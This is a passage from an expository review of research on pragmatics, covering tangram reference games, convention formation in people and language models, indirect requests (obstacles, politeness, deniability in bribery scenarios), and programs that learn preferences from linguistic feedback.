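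One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth trial, the director called it "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first trial and eight in the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The steepest drop came between the first trial and the second.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this as something the two partners achieve together. The director proposes a way of seeing the figure, and the matcher accepts it, questions it or suggests a better one. Once both have accepted a description, the director can rely on it next time. The share of figures that needed only a single description and an "okay" from the matcher rose from 18% in the first trial to 84% in the last.

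Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, repeated the task online with 83 pairs who typed their messages. In the first round, 75% of matchers sent at least one message, and about half of all matchers' messages contained a question mark. In the last round, only 4% sent any. Directors shortened their description of a figure more after the matcher had chosen it correctly than after a mistake. A mistake on one figure did not lead them to say more about the next, so they seem to have kept track of which descriptions had worked.

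Speakers also dropped whole phrases rather than scattered words, and the words they kept were mostly those that distinguished one figure from the others. The most distinctive word in a first description was still in use at the end 24% to 31% of the time, compared with at most 7% for a word picked at random.

Practice alone doesn't explain the shortening. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1992 experiment by Hupet and Chantraine in which people repeatedly described the same figures for an imagined partner who would read the descriptions later. Their descriptions did not get shorter, and some grew longer.

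### Why the first description is long

The basic RSA model assumes that speaker and listener agree on what words mean. Hawkins and colleagues instead let the speaker be unsure how her partner will understand each word. In their example, there are two objects and the speaker has two words for the one she means. She thinks each word has a 55% chance of pointing her partner to the right object.

If she uses one word, she misleads him with probability 0.45. If she uses both, they both mislead him with probability 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.2, and both work with probability about 0.3. In the remaining half of cases the two words conflict, and he is no worse off than before she spoke. The longer description takes more effort but makes a false belief less than half as likely.

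When he picks the right object, she becomes more confident in both words. Once each has a 95% chance of working alone, adding the second can lower the risk of a mistake by at most five percentage points. It still takes as much effort to say, so she drops it. Which word she keeps depends partly on chance, but from then on that word has a record of success that the other lacks. Two pairs can therefore end up with different names for the same figure.

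The speaker in this model considers only whether her partner will understand her now, so a long first description can occur without any planning for later rounds. A customer's long first message in the flight game could likewise reflect doubt that the assistant will book the right flight in that round.

### Habit and preference

Repeated reference also helps explain how a traveller could come to say "JetBlue" out of habit, whatever she thinks of the airline. Once the agent has understood the name, the traveller has a reason to use it again. Hawkins and colleagues note earlier evidence that partners keep using an established label even after the objects around it have changed.

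The Stanford pairs behaved similarly. In the first trial, directors' descriptions got 4.6 words shorter with each position they filled, as fewer figures remained to be confused with the target. By the sixth trial, the drop was only 0.4 words per position. This was partly because the descriptions were already short, but Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also take it as a sign that pairs were using their agreed descriptions however many figures remained. The speaker who says "JetBlue" may likewise have settled on the word three months ago, so comparing it with the other words that would fit today's list may not explain why she chose it. A pragmatic listener would do better to give most weight to the first time she used it and to any later occasion when she changed it.

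Partners learn something more general than a list of names. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), 151 pairs described tangrams before and after a series of rounds together, and the conventions they formed carried over to figures they had never discussed with each other. An agent who has learned how a traveller talks about flights to Boston may thus understand her words better when she asks about Denver, but not necessarily her tastes.

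### What happens with a new partner

In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) had directors complete six trials with one matcher and then six more with another. The conditions, each with eight groups, differed in what the second matcher had witnessed of the first six trials.

| The second matcher had… | Words per figure, last trial with first matcher | Words per figure, first trial with second matcher |
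|---|---|---|
| sat beside the director in silence | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| watched and listened by video from another room | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| listened in the same room without seeing the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |
| heard and seen nothing | 8.2 | 30.4 |

Directors used nearly four times as many words with a complete newcomer as they had just been using. They also used fewer words with a person who had sat beside them than with one who had followed everything on a screen, although both had seen and heard the same things. Speakers apparently want some sign that a listener was taking part before they rely on what the listener knows. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, and the video condition used students from a different university.

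Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark searched the transcripts for directors proposing labels to the second matcher for later use, such as calling a figure "stair climber" from then on after identifying it, and found no sign of this. The directors could have planned ahead this way, because they knew from the start that they would do six trials with him and already had short labels that worked. The first trial with a newcomer took fewer words than the first trial with the original matcher (30.4 against 40.7), probably because directors had already worked out how to see the figures. After that, descriptions shortened at about the same rate as before.

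This counts against the idea that people routinely choose words for their later usefulness, but it isn't decisive, because proposing a label takes extra words and the pair would soon arrive at one anyway. The mushroom guides, who did adapt to the number of later choices, couldn't explain themselves later. A speaker who can return to the matter in the next round loses less by considering only the current one.

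After enough new partners, speakers no longer start over with each one. Hawkins and colleagues put 92 people into groups of four, where each person played with the other three in turn. Descriptions got shorter as each pair played and longer again when partners changed, but the first description for each new partner was shorter than the first one for the partner before. Practice may explain some of this, as it seems to have for the earlier directors. But people who were not currently playing together also came to use more of the same words, which practice alone would not produce.

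Their model explains both changes by having the speaker keep two sets of expectations, one about this partner and one about people in general. If one partner understands "the martini", that may be particular to him, but if three do, the fourth probably will too. A speaker who treated all her partners as the same person would not go back to longer descriptions when the partner changed, and one who kept them entirely separate would start at full length with each new partner.

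### Early statements, later silence

Together, the two kinds of game suggest how a speaker can say a lot at first and almost nothing later, even though her preferences stay the same. Her first statement has to guard against misunderstanding and may also apply to later rounds. Each correct response then gives her less reason to repeat it.

The same thing can happen to an unstated constraint. Suppose a traveller would lose 20 points of utility from an overnight stopover and 1 point from the effort of saying she wants to avoid one. She thinks a new agent has a 50% chance of avoiding it unprompted, so staying silent would lose her 10 points on average, and she tells him. Once he knows, she puts the chance at 97%. Staying silent would now lose her only 0.6 points on average, so she never mentions stopovers again.

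If another agent takes over and reads only her recent messages, he won't see the constraint. He may even take her silence as evidence that she doesn't mind stopovers, which would be reasonable if these were her first messages to anyone. But she is silent because she already told the previous agent. If she doesn't realise that the agent has changed, she will keep leaving the constraint out, saving 1 and losing an average of 10 on each trip where stopovers are a risk.

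Newcomers can often understand the words that remain. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, showed single exchanges from earlier tangram games to people who had not played in them. In their first test, 60 readers chose the right figure out of 12 in 62% of cases, compared with 8% by guessing. Readers tended to do slightly worse with descriptions from the last round than with those from the first, but the difference was clear only in a second experiment, and even then not for every kind of game. Descriptions were easier to understand when they resembled what other groups had said about the figures.

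So outsiders can partly understand partners' shorthand, because a phrase like "the ice skater" still describes something that looks like an ice skater. But the people who had played the games did better than these readers, and Boyce and colleagues cite earlier work in which listeners who heard a whole game understood more than those who joined in the third round.

A newcomer has more trouble with information that speakers no longer mention than with information they have shortened to a label, because he has nothing to interpret. The tangram experiments can't show how well speakers restore that information. Directors had to refer to every figure, which reminded them to explain it, whereas a traveller has no similar reminder of a rule she last mentioned a year ago.

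### Do language models form conventions?

Several recent studies have had language models that can process images play the same kind of game. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with recordings of 42 human pairs. The models succeeded in 95% of rounds and the people in nearly all. Late in the session, the people were using about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, while the models were still using about 90%. A person might call a figure "the batman", while a model would describe its colour, prongs, base and notch every time.

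The two models in a pair used much of the same vocabulary. To test whether they had developed a convention together, Wang and colleagues made artificial pairs by matching rounds from two different conversations about the same shape at a similar stage. Any overlap that came from a shared history should disappear in these pairs. About a fifth of turns in real human conversations contained an expression that the partners shared, compared with very few in the artificial pairs. For GPT-5, the figure was about 98% in both, so the overlap came from the models' common way of describing shapes and from the length of their messages.

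The models had less opportunity than people to form conventions. A session ended whenever a model gave away the code that identified the target, so pairs of models mentioned each figure only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. But people had already shortened their descriptions by the second mention, while the models had hardly shortened theirs. The study tested a single model from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

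Other studies have conflicting results on how well models do over repeated rounds. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), models kept giving needlessly long descriptions and accuracy fell from round to round. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of models became more accurate than pairs of people and settled on stable ways of referring to each figure, but their messages shrank only from 58 words to 56. Models can therefore settle on stable wording without shortening it much, though in people the two usually go together.

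Prompts account for much of the difference in length. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) reports that models shorten repeated descriptions when told forcefully to use few words, but not when asked to be concise yet informative. This fits the explanation that human speakers drop words to save effort. A model saves no effort by using fewer words, so it needs some other incentive. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) provides one in training, by having models play simulated games that reward success and penalise long messages. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) aims for a general-purpose model that also adapts this way outside such games.

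A model needs more than brevity to be a good partner. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, prompting models for more humanlike messages brought message length close to that of human pairs, but pairs of one person and one model still did poorly. When the models described figures to a person, they did not adjust to whether their previous descriptions had worked. The human directors studied by Hawkins and colleagues did adjust, shortening a description only as far as their partner's choices showed that the partner could follow it.

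## Experiments on indirect requests: obstacles, politeness and deniability

The players in the flight and tangram games did better the more clearly their partners understood them, but not every speaker benefits from being clearly understood. Someone who asks a superior for help may want to seem less demanding than she is, and a driver who offers a policeman a bribe may not want an honest officer to understand the offer. Researchers have proposed three main reasons why people make requests indirectly: to ask about something that might prevent the listener from complying, to be polite, or to be able to deny what they meant.

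### Asking about obstacles

A customer who wants a newspaper might ask, "Do you have a copy of the Times?" The shop may have sold out, so she asks about that and leaves the shopkeeper to infer that she wants to buy one. According to the obstacle hypothesis, which Trott and Bergen trace to Francik and Clark (1985) and Gibbs (1986), speakers word a request to deal with the greatest obstacle to the listener's carrying it out. Gibbs found that people read requests faster when the wording referred to that obstacle.

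*Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation* (Sarathy, Tsuetaki and colleagues, 2020) takes a similar rule from Brown's (1980) linguistic work. Under this rule, speakers ask "Can you…?" when they are unsure whether the listener is able to do something, and "Will you…?" when they are unsure whether the listener is willing.

Asking whether someone can do something can save a turn when the question also serves as a request. Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, gives the example "Can you tell me the square root of 10?" If the listener is reading a newspaper in an easy chair, this is a real question as well as a request, so he should give the answer if he can and say so if he can't. If he has been reading square roots out of a table, the question is only a polite form of request, because both people know he can answer.

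Clark had an assistant phone 950 local merchants with ordinary questions and write down their replies. A merchant who took the literal question seriously would answer it before giving the information ("Yes, it's six"). When she asked 30 shopkeepers, "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?", none of them did so, and they simply told her the time. Among liquor merchants, 8% answered the literal question when she asked for the closing time this way, and 16% did when she asked for the price of a bottle of whiskey, which about a third of them had to look up. The difference fits the idea that people take the literal question more seriously when there is a real obstacle to giving the information, but it was only marginally significant. Most of those who said "yes" about the price were also about to leave the phone to check it.

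The obstacle account explains why a customer asks whether the shop has the Times, but not why a caller asks whether a shopkeeper could tell her when he closes, since neither of them doubts that he can. "Could you" has become a standard way to soften a request, and the usual explanation is politeness.

### Politeness

Brown and Levinson (1987) proposed that people cooperate to protect each other's face, meaning the approval and freedom of action that a person can claim in dealing with others. A request threatens the listener's face because it presumes on their time or goodwill. According to Lee and Pinker's summary of the theory in *Rationales for Indirect Speech* (2010), the threat is greater when the two people are less close, when the listener has more power over the speaker, and when the request is larger. As the threat grows, the speaker should move from friendliness ("one workaholic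 to another") to deference ("I'm really sorry to bother you"), and finally to a hint that doesn't literally ask for anything.

A question about an obstacle can also protect face. Clark points out that a friend who hears "Can you loan me $100?" can decline by saying that he doesn't have that much at the moment. But on the obstacle account, the wording of a request should depend on what the speaker is unsure of, whereas on the politeness account it should depend on the speaker's relationship to the listener and the size of the favour.

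Brown and Levinson's theory doesn't give the probability that a speaker will use a particular sentence. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, calculate this by adding two goals to the RSA model. In their example, Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how it was. She thinks it deserves somewhere between zero and three hearts, and scores each thing she could say by

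U(u) = ω₁ × Inform(u) + ω₂ × Kind(u) + ω₃ × Present(u) − cost(u)

Inform is the logarithm of the probability Bob assigns to her true opinion after hearing u. Kind is the number of hearts he then expects the poem to deserve, whether or not it deserves them. Present is the logarithm of the probability he assigns to her having the mixture of honesty and kindness she wants him to see. The cost rises with the number of words, and the three weights sum to 1.

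An example with invented and simplified numbers shows why the third goal matters. Ann thinks the poem deserves no hearts, and she is considering three replies:

| Ann says that the poem… | Probability Bob gives to zero hearts | Hearts Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| was terrible | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| wasn't terrible | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| was amazing | 0.01 | 2.9 |

If she cares only about informing him and being kind, "it wasn't terrible" scores highest only when the weight on informing is between 0.378 and 0.385. Even then its lead is about 0.01 at most, which the penalty for an extra word could easily cancel. Above that range she calls the poem terrible, and below it she calls it amazing.

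This changes when Ann wants to look good. "Terrible" makes her seem blunt, and "amazing" leaves Bob wondering whether she was just being nice. "It wasn't terrible" avoids the harshest word without praising the poem, so he is more likely to think she cares about both honesty and his feelings. If this reply made him three times as likely to think so as either of the others, its score would gain ln 3, or about 1.1, before weighting.

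Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people online. Each read 12 scenarios, which paired each of the four possible ratings of the listener's work with each of three aims for the speaker: to give accurate feedback, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. Participants chose what the speaker would say by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the work was bad, they chose negative forms such as "It wasn't terrible" more often if the speaker had both aims than if she had only one.

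The full model accounted for 97% of the variation in participants' choices. A version without the aim of being kind accounted for 96%, one without the aim of looking good for 92%, and one with only the aim of informing for 83%. These differences are small, partly because participants almost never chose some of the sentences, which any reasonable model can predict. Yoon and colleagues therefore also compared how probable each version made the data, averaged over its possible settings, a method that penalises needless flexibility. By this measure, the full model made the data more than 50,000 times as probable as the next best version did. It was also the only version with a strong preference for "It wasn't terrible" and "It wasn't bad" when the work deserved no hearts and the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind.

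| Speaker's aim | Weight on informing | Weight on kindness | Weight on looking good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate feedback | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Making the listener feel good | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

Looking good has the largest weight in every row, although the instructions never mentioned it. This weight may reflect how people think about feedback, but Yoon and colleagues estimated the weights separately for each aim, from the same choices they then used the model to explain. These weights, like the weight on helpfulness in the mushroom experiments, may therefore not carry over to new situations.

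A model can also fit the data well overall but miss the effect being studied. *I won't lie, it wasn't amazing* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version of the model that accounted for 96% of the variation. The researchers had expected a speaker with both aims to use more negative forms than one who only wanted to be kind. Participants' choices showed this difference clearly, but it almost disappeared in the fitted model.

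Both studies concern feedback, in which a speaker can disclose or disguise a true rating in hearts. Requests involve no such rating. The same goals could plausibly make someone soften a request, but Yoon and colleagues leave open whether their model can account for questions like "You couldn't possibly tell me the time, could you?"

### Deniability and the bribe game

Politeness theory assumes that speaker and listener are cooperating. In *The logic of indirect speech*, Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008) object that people often hint when their interests conflict, as in threats, bribes and sexual advances. They propose that a hint gives the speaker plausible deniability. A willing listener can act on the hint, while an unwilling one can't easily hold it against the speaker.

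Their main example is a driver who has run a red light and is thinking of bribing the officer. He can say nothing and take the ticket. He can make an open offer: "If you let me go without a ticket, I'll pay you $50." Or he can hint that it might be best to "take care of it here". He doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt or honest. Suppose that the bribe costs 50, the ticket 200 and an arrest for bribery 1,000, that half of all officers are corrupt, and that only corrupt officers act on the hint:

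| | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Open bribe | 50 | 1,000 | 525 |
| Hint | 50 | 200 | 125 |

Hinting at a bribe is the best option because it works as well as an open bribe if the officer is corrupt and leaves the speaker no worse off than staying silent if the officer is honest.

This advantage depends on the two kinds of officer reacting differently. Let k be the probability that a corrupt officer accepts the hint and h the probability that an honest one makes an arrest because of it. The expected cost of hinting is then

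200 − 75k + 400h

If every corrupt officer accepts, the hint is worse for the driver than silence when honest officers arrest him more than 18.75% of the time. If only half of the corrupt officers accept, that limit falls to about 9.4%. If corrupt and honest officers are equally likely to act on the hint (k = h), making it clearer always leaves the driver worse off, so he should say nothing.

Pinker and colleagues show more generally that whenever corrupt and honest officers are equally likely to act on a hint, the driver's best choice is silence or an open bribe. With these costs, the driver should offer an open bribe if fewer than 15.8% of officers are honest, and otherwise keep quiet. A hint can be the best choice only if corrupt officers are more likely to accept it than honest officers are to arrest the driver for it.

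A hint can also be too weak. If one corrupt officer in ten misses it and honest officers never act on it, the driver does better with an open bribe once fewer than about 1.8% of officers are honest. He is then so unlikely to meet an honest officer that making sure a corrupt one understands matters more.

Pinker and colleagues argue that an honest officer may hesitate to make an arrest even if he understands the hint just as well, because innocent drivers sometimes say the same thing. A court might not convict, and the officer might face a complaint of false arrest. In Lee and Pinker's example, a corrupt officer needs to be 80% certain that the driver is offering a bribe before he takes the money, and an honest one needs to be 99% certain before he makes an arrest. The driver should then choose words that leave either officer between 80% and 99% certain.

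*Communication and deniability* adds that speakers can in theory always deny an implied meaning, but that some denials are far more believable than others. For example, a driver who hands over a banknote with his licence and talks about "taking care of things here" will find it hard to explain what else he meant.

### Do people hint when it pays?

Lee and Pinker tested the game on Harvard students, who imagined driving through a corrupt former Soviet republic. For each of eight counties, a guidebook gave the share of honest officers and the costs of the bribe, the ticket and an arrest. Participants divided 100 points among four things they might say, from an open offer of money to "I've really learned my lesson".

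In two of the counties, 10% of officers were honest. In one, the bribe cost $30, the ticket $60 and an arrest $300. If honest officers ignore hints, the formula shows that a hint costs less on average than an open bribe when more than 11% of corrupt officers understand it, because a driver whose hint fails pays only a small ticket. In the other, the bribe cost $40, the ticket $360 and an arrest $400, so a hint is better only if more than 98.6% of corrupt officers understand it. A driver facing an expensive ticket should therefore speak more openly.

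On average, participants did speak more openly when the ticket was expensive and less openly when more officers were honest. They also thought an honest officer was less likely to arrest a driver for a hint than a corrupt officer was to accept it, as the theory requires. But only 26 of the 51 students who began the questionnaire finished it, and Lee and Pinker analysed 23. The practice rounds had also shown participants how their offers turned out, which gave them some training in treating their choice of words as a gamble.

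Participants often stayed rather vague even when every officer was corrupt and an open offer carried no risk of arrest, which financial incentives don't explain. Lee and Pinker suggest that participants still felt uncomfortable offering money to someone with authority over them. They extend the theory to cases where nobody risks a fine. A restaurant critic whose magazine had sent him to bribe head waiters for a table dreaded doing it, and asked only whether there was any way to shorten his wait. A head waiter normally decides who sits where, and an open bribe treats him as someone with a table to sell. Both people are embarrassed if he refuses it, whereas a diner whose hint is ignored just waits for a table.

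The theory also has to explain why people use hints that any adult would understand, such as "Would you like to come up and see my etchings?" Pinker and colleagues argue that, unlike a hint, an open proposition would create common knowledge, in which each person knows that the other knows, and knows that the other knows this too. After a hint, two friends can go on as before because neither has to acknowledge the proposition. This argument makes the theory apply much more widely but also harder to refute, since almost any hint spares someone an open acknowledgement.

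### Setting politeness against deniability

If hints are an extreme form of politeness, people should use them when asking a powerful stranger for a big favor. Lee and Pinker asked 114 people how an employee would request help with a difficult analysis. The scenario varied the listener's power (new colleague or supervisor), the social distance (old roommate or near-stranger) and the size of the task (minutes or hours). As power and social distance increased, participants moved from a blunt request to an apologetic one, as politeness theory predicts, but they didn't then move on to hints. The apologetic request was the most popular choice in all eight versions, and hints never received more than 34% of the choices.

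The same people usually chose hints in three other scenarios. The share was 91% for a man propositioning a woman after a date, 86% for a professor threatening a student, and 58% for a driver bribing a policeman. Participants did not see these requests as greater threats to face overall than the most demanding favour. In the seduction scenario, 48% said they didn't know how much of an imposition the request was, compared with 2% to 8% for the favours. Lee and Pinker take this as a sign that what matters is the speaker's uncertainty about whether the listener would welcome the request.

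This is good evidence that hints aren't simply the most polite way to ask. It is weaker evidence for deniability, because threats, bribes and seductions differ from requests for help in many ways. The hints for the favour were also rather poor. In one, the employee said the listener had "the perfect background for this" but never mentioned needing anything.

Yoon and colleagues reply that people are polite even to friends, with whom they have little reason to be guarded, so explaining ordinary politeness may not require a separate theory of deniability. They accept that deniability probably matters more where there is real conflict. So the disagreement is partly about which cases are typical.

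In *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals*, Gotzner and Scontras (2026) used listeners' interpretations to study why speakers are indirect. People tend to take "not happy" to mean sad more than they take "not sad" to mean happy. This could be because listeners assume that the speaker is avoiding a hurtful word (politeness) or that she wants to be able to take the criticism back (deniability). In separate experiments with 60 people each, the researchers described different kinds of speaker and asked participants what each one meant by such phrases.

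Participants showed the difference between "not happy" and "not sad" when the speaker regularly denied what she had implied, but no clear difference when she stood by it. In the politeness experiment, the difference was clear for a speaker who cared about her own image but not for one who cared about other people's feelings, the opposite of what the classic theory predicts. Gotzner and Scontras conclude that deniability is the main cause.

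The estimates are less decisive than that. In their combined analysis, the difference was 0.31 for the speaker who denied things (likely range 0.01 to 0.61) and 0.24 for the polite one (−0.07 to 0.55), so the first range only just excludes zero and the second only just includes it. The largest estimate, 0.45, was for the speaker who cared about her own image. That result fits the large weight on looking good in Yoon and colleagues' model at least as well as it fits deniability.

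### How listeners respond

The most useful of Clark's experiments for the question of preferences is one in which his assistant phoned 200 restaurants to ask about credit cards. Five kinds of card were in use in the area. Clark reasoned that a caller with just one card would ask about it by name, a caller with all five would ask about "credit cards", and a caller with some of them would ask about "any kinds of credit cards", because she needed to know which. A restaurateur who reasoned backwards from her words would list his cards for the last caller and see no need to do so for the first. These were the replies from restaurants that could truthfully say yes:

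| "Do you accept…" | Said only "yes" | Said which cards they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| "Master Charge cards?" | 94% | 6% |
| "American Express cards?" | 100% | 0% |
| "credit cards?" | 44% | 54% |
| "any kinds of credit cards?" | 10% | 89% |

Clark's account of these replies resembles the inference from "the JetBlue flight". The caller hasn't said which cards she carries, but they would affect how she asks, so the listener can infer them from her words. But nobody asked the restaurateurs which cards they thought she had. They may have simply heard "any kinds" as a request for a list, without reasoning about her cards.

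Other replies are harder to explain by wording alone. Of the restaurateurs who took no cards and heard one of the two general questions, 38% also told her how else she could pay, usually by personal cheque. Several mentioned that they were closed that night, although she had asked only about cards. They were responding to her apparent plan to eat there, which requires an open restaurant and some way to pay.

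A stated reason could also change how merchants took a question. A caller asked liquor merchants whether a bottle of whiskey cost more than $5. Half of them answered yes or no when she had said only that she wanted to buy some bourbon, and two thirds did when she had said that she had $5 to spend. The others just gave the price. Once she had mentioned the $5, the point of her question was whether the bottle was within that limit.

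### What the speaker knows

Listeners also consider what the speaker knows. Trott and Bergen had people read short stories that ended with a remark like "It's really cold in this car". The reader always knew that the heater was broken, but the speaker knew in only half the versions. In the first experiment, with 42 people, readers took the remark as a request 76% of the time when the speaker didn't know about the problem and 30% when she did. A second experiment gave almost the same result.

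In those two experiments, the answer that treated the remark as a mere comment also mentioned the broken heater, so readers could have chosen by remembering who knew about it. A third experiment asked only whether the speaker was making a request. The difference remained but was much smaller, at 57% to 42%. Some readers may have noticed what the speaker knew without using it to work out what she meant.

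Readers who were better at reasoning about other people's thoughts relied more on the speaker's knowledge when interpreting what was said. Trott and Bergen measured this ability with questions about the unspoken feelings of a couple in a Hemingway story. Scores on these questions predicted readers' interpretations even after accounting for how well they had understood the plot, but whether readers mentioned the characters' thoughts without a prompt did not. A listener who is poor at this kind of reasoning may therefore miss a hint that seems clear to the speaker.

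Such reasoning may not be necessary for every indirect request. Trott and Bergen cite studies in which children with autism, who often have difficulty working out what others know, understood and acted on indirect requests. Readers in the experiments also had as much time as they liked, whereas a listener in conversation has to respond almost at once.

Sarathy and colleagues asked what a machine would need to know to make the same distinction. They searched more than 15,000 utterances from people working on tasks together or directing a robot. They looked for pairs in which nearly the same words were a request in one setting and an ordinary question in another, and found 20. From these they built a program that treats "Can you do this?" as a request only if the speaker:

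- wants the listener to do it,
- believes that he is able to,
- believes that he is willing to, and
- believes that he has a duty to.

An obstacle might lie in any of the last three conditions. The speaker asks about the one she is unsure of, and the listener considers what the speaker believes about each. Sarathy and colleagues stress that the speaker's beliefs are what matter. An earlier robot system would carry out any action it judged possible, even if the speaker thought it impossible and was only asking whether it could be done.

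Their program gave the right reading for all 20 pairs, but they had developed it on those same pairs, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on new ones. They also identified the relevant facts about each situation by hand, whereas a real listener has to notice, for example, that the speaker was out of the room when the heater broke.

### Complying with the letter of a request

Listeners, like speakers, can take advantage of what a request leaves unsaid. Suppose a mother tells her teenage son to be in his room by ten, and he is there at ten but leaves by the window at five past. Bridgers and colleagues study such loopholes, in which someone complies with the letter of a request but not its purpose. People who do this show that they understand the constraint they are evading. If the son hadn't understood that he was supposed to stay in, he would have had no reason to go to his room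 first.

The literal meaning of a speaker's words gives the listener some deniability, because he can claim to have done what she said. A listener who breaks an unstated constraint may therefore have understood it perfectly but not wanted to comply.

### Misreading polite and guarded speakers

This is a problem for a listener who assumes that speakers choose their words only to inform him. An agent asks a traveller whether she minds an early flight, and she says, "Whatever's easiest for you." Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she minds, and that people who speak frankly say this 10% of the time if they mind and 80% if they don't. Taking her to be frank, he concludes that there is only an 11% chance that she minds. But if half of all travellers are being polite, and polite travellers say it 80% of the time whether they mind or not, the right figure is 36%, and he could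 easily book the early flight for someone who minds.

A listener makes a different mistake when he doesn't realise that the speaker is hiding a preference. In the earlier JetBlue example, 70% of travellers who care about the departure time ask for "the early flight", but only 30% of those who care about the airline do, so an agent who hears this request lowers his probability that the airline matters from 0.5 to 0.3. Now suppose that the agent works for JetBlue, and that travellers who care about flying JetBlue hide it because they fear paying more. If 70% of them also ask for "the early flight", the request isn't evidence either way, and the agent should keep his probability at 0.5.

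People seem to make some allowance for this. Gotzner and Scontras found that participants were less inclined to draw the negative conclusion from a speaker who regularly denied her implications than from one who stood by them. But the experimenters had told participants what kind of speaker she was, whereas an agent usually has to judge that from the same few sentences he is using to learn her tastes.

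### Comparing these accounts with the horizon account

The horizon account, in which a speaker says more about her preferences when the listener has later choices to make, concerns a different aspect of wording from politeness. "Would you mind booking me the JetBlue flight?" is more polite than "Book the JetBlue flight", but both name the airline and leave out the price. A traveller could plan for her agent's later choices when deciding which feature to mention, and consider his feelings when deciding how to ask. To tell the accounts apart, an experiment would have to change one circumstance at a time:

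| Account | Wording should change with… |
|---|---|
| Horizon | how many later choices the listener will base on it |
| Obstacles | what the speaker thinks might prevent the listener from complying |
| Politeness | the listener's power, how close the two are, and how much she is asking |
| Deniability | the chance that the listener is hostile, and what he could do to her |

The horizon and deniability accounts make opposite predictions when the agent works for the airline and could use what a traveller tells him to raise her fare. The horizon account assumes she considers only how useful her words are, so it predicts that she will become more open as the number of expected bookings grows. The deniability account predicts that she will stay guarded.

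The experiments described so far don't test this. Lee and Pinker's scenarios and those of Gotzner and Scontras compared politeness with deniability but didn't vary how many later choices the listener would make. The mushroom experiment varied the number of later choices, but its guides advised fictional tourists, whom they had no reason to fear and little reason to flatter.

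## Systems that learn preferences from what people say

The flight-booking learner inferred a customer's tastes from her requests, made before the assistant acted. People also comment afterwards, and they reveal some preferences only when they see a result they dislike. Researchers first built programs to learn from such comments in small games, where the experimenter had decided what the speaker should want. They have since used logs from deployed chatbots, which contain far more talk but no record of what the users actually wanted.

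### Praise, commands and descriptions

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, had 104 pairs of people play a game much like the one they later used to compare telling with showing. The learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes, which here were worth between −10 and 10 points. After each of the ten rounds, the teacher, who alone could see the values, could write anything to the learner. The messages took three forms:

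- Evaluative feedback praises or criticises what the learner did ("Keep it up excellent").
- Imperative feedback is an instruction in hindsight ("Top left would have been better").
- Descriptive feedback states how good or bad a feature is ("I think Yellow is bad").

Praise or criticism appeared in 63% of rounds and descriptions in 34%. Instructions appeared in only 6%, probably because the best route was hard to put into words. Teachers mostly described features at first and moved to praise as the learner improved. When learners did badly in the sixth round, teachers went back to describing features.

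To learn from all three forms, a program first gives each message a number for how positive or negative it is. It then works out which features the message is about. Praise is about everything the robot has just collected, a hindsight instruction is about everything in the place it names, and a description is about the feature it mentions. The program assumes that

sentiment ≈ w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each w is the weight of a feature in the teacher's reward function, and each f is that feature's share of what the message is about. After every message, the program updates its estimates of the weights by Bayes' rule.

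Suppose the robot has collected one pink square and one blue circle, and the teacher writes "good job". Then f is ½ for each, so the program learns that the two are good on average but nothing about the difference between them. If the teacher writes "pink squares are good", f is 1 for pink squares, and the program can look for more of them. The program can still learn the difference from praise eventually, if the robot collects the two in different combinations.

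Sumers and colleagues built three such learners. A literal one used a sentiment dictionary and hand-written rules for matching words to features. A pragmatic one added the assumptions that a bare mention, such as "pink circles", is praise and that features the teacher doesn't mention are probably not worth collecting. The third was a small neural network trained on the human pairs' messages to predict the weights without any of these rules. Another 148 people then each taught one of the three.

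| Learner | Average share of the highest possible score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic | 42.8% |
| Human | 44.3% |

The human learners also had an advantage over the programs because they saw their score after each round, yet the pragmatic learner came close to matching them. Its extra assumptions helped most with descriptions. In a separate test on descriptions from many teachers, it scored 58.2%, compared with 40.6% for the literal learner.

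Under the second assumption, silence counts as evidence. This is reasonable in this game because a teacher has good reason to mention the valuable shapes, but it would be risky with a traveller who names an airline and leaves out most of what she cares about.

The network did better than the literal learner when it learned from many teachers' messages at once, but no better when it learned from one person. It also misinterpreted descriptions of bad features, because teachers seldom wrote them, leaving few in its training data.

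### Combining words with actions

A listener can often watch the speaker as well as hear her. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, studied this with a maze in which a person and a robot work together to reach one of four coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, which open only with a key of the same colour. In one scene, the person asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" She could walk to the green gem without help, and she would have asked about the red door if she wanted the red gem. That leaves the yellow and blue gems, and her later movements show which one she wants.

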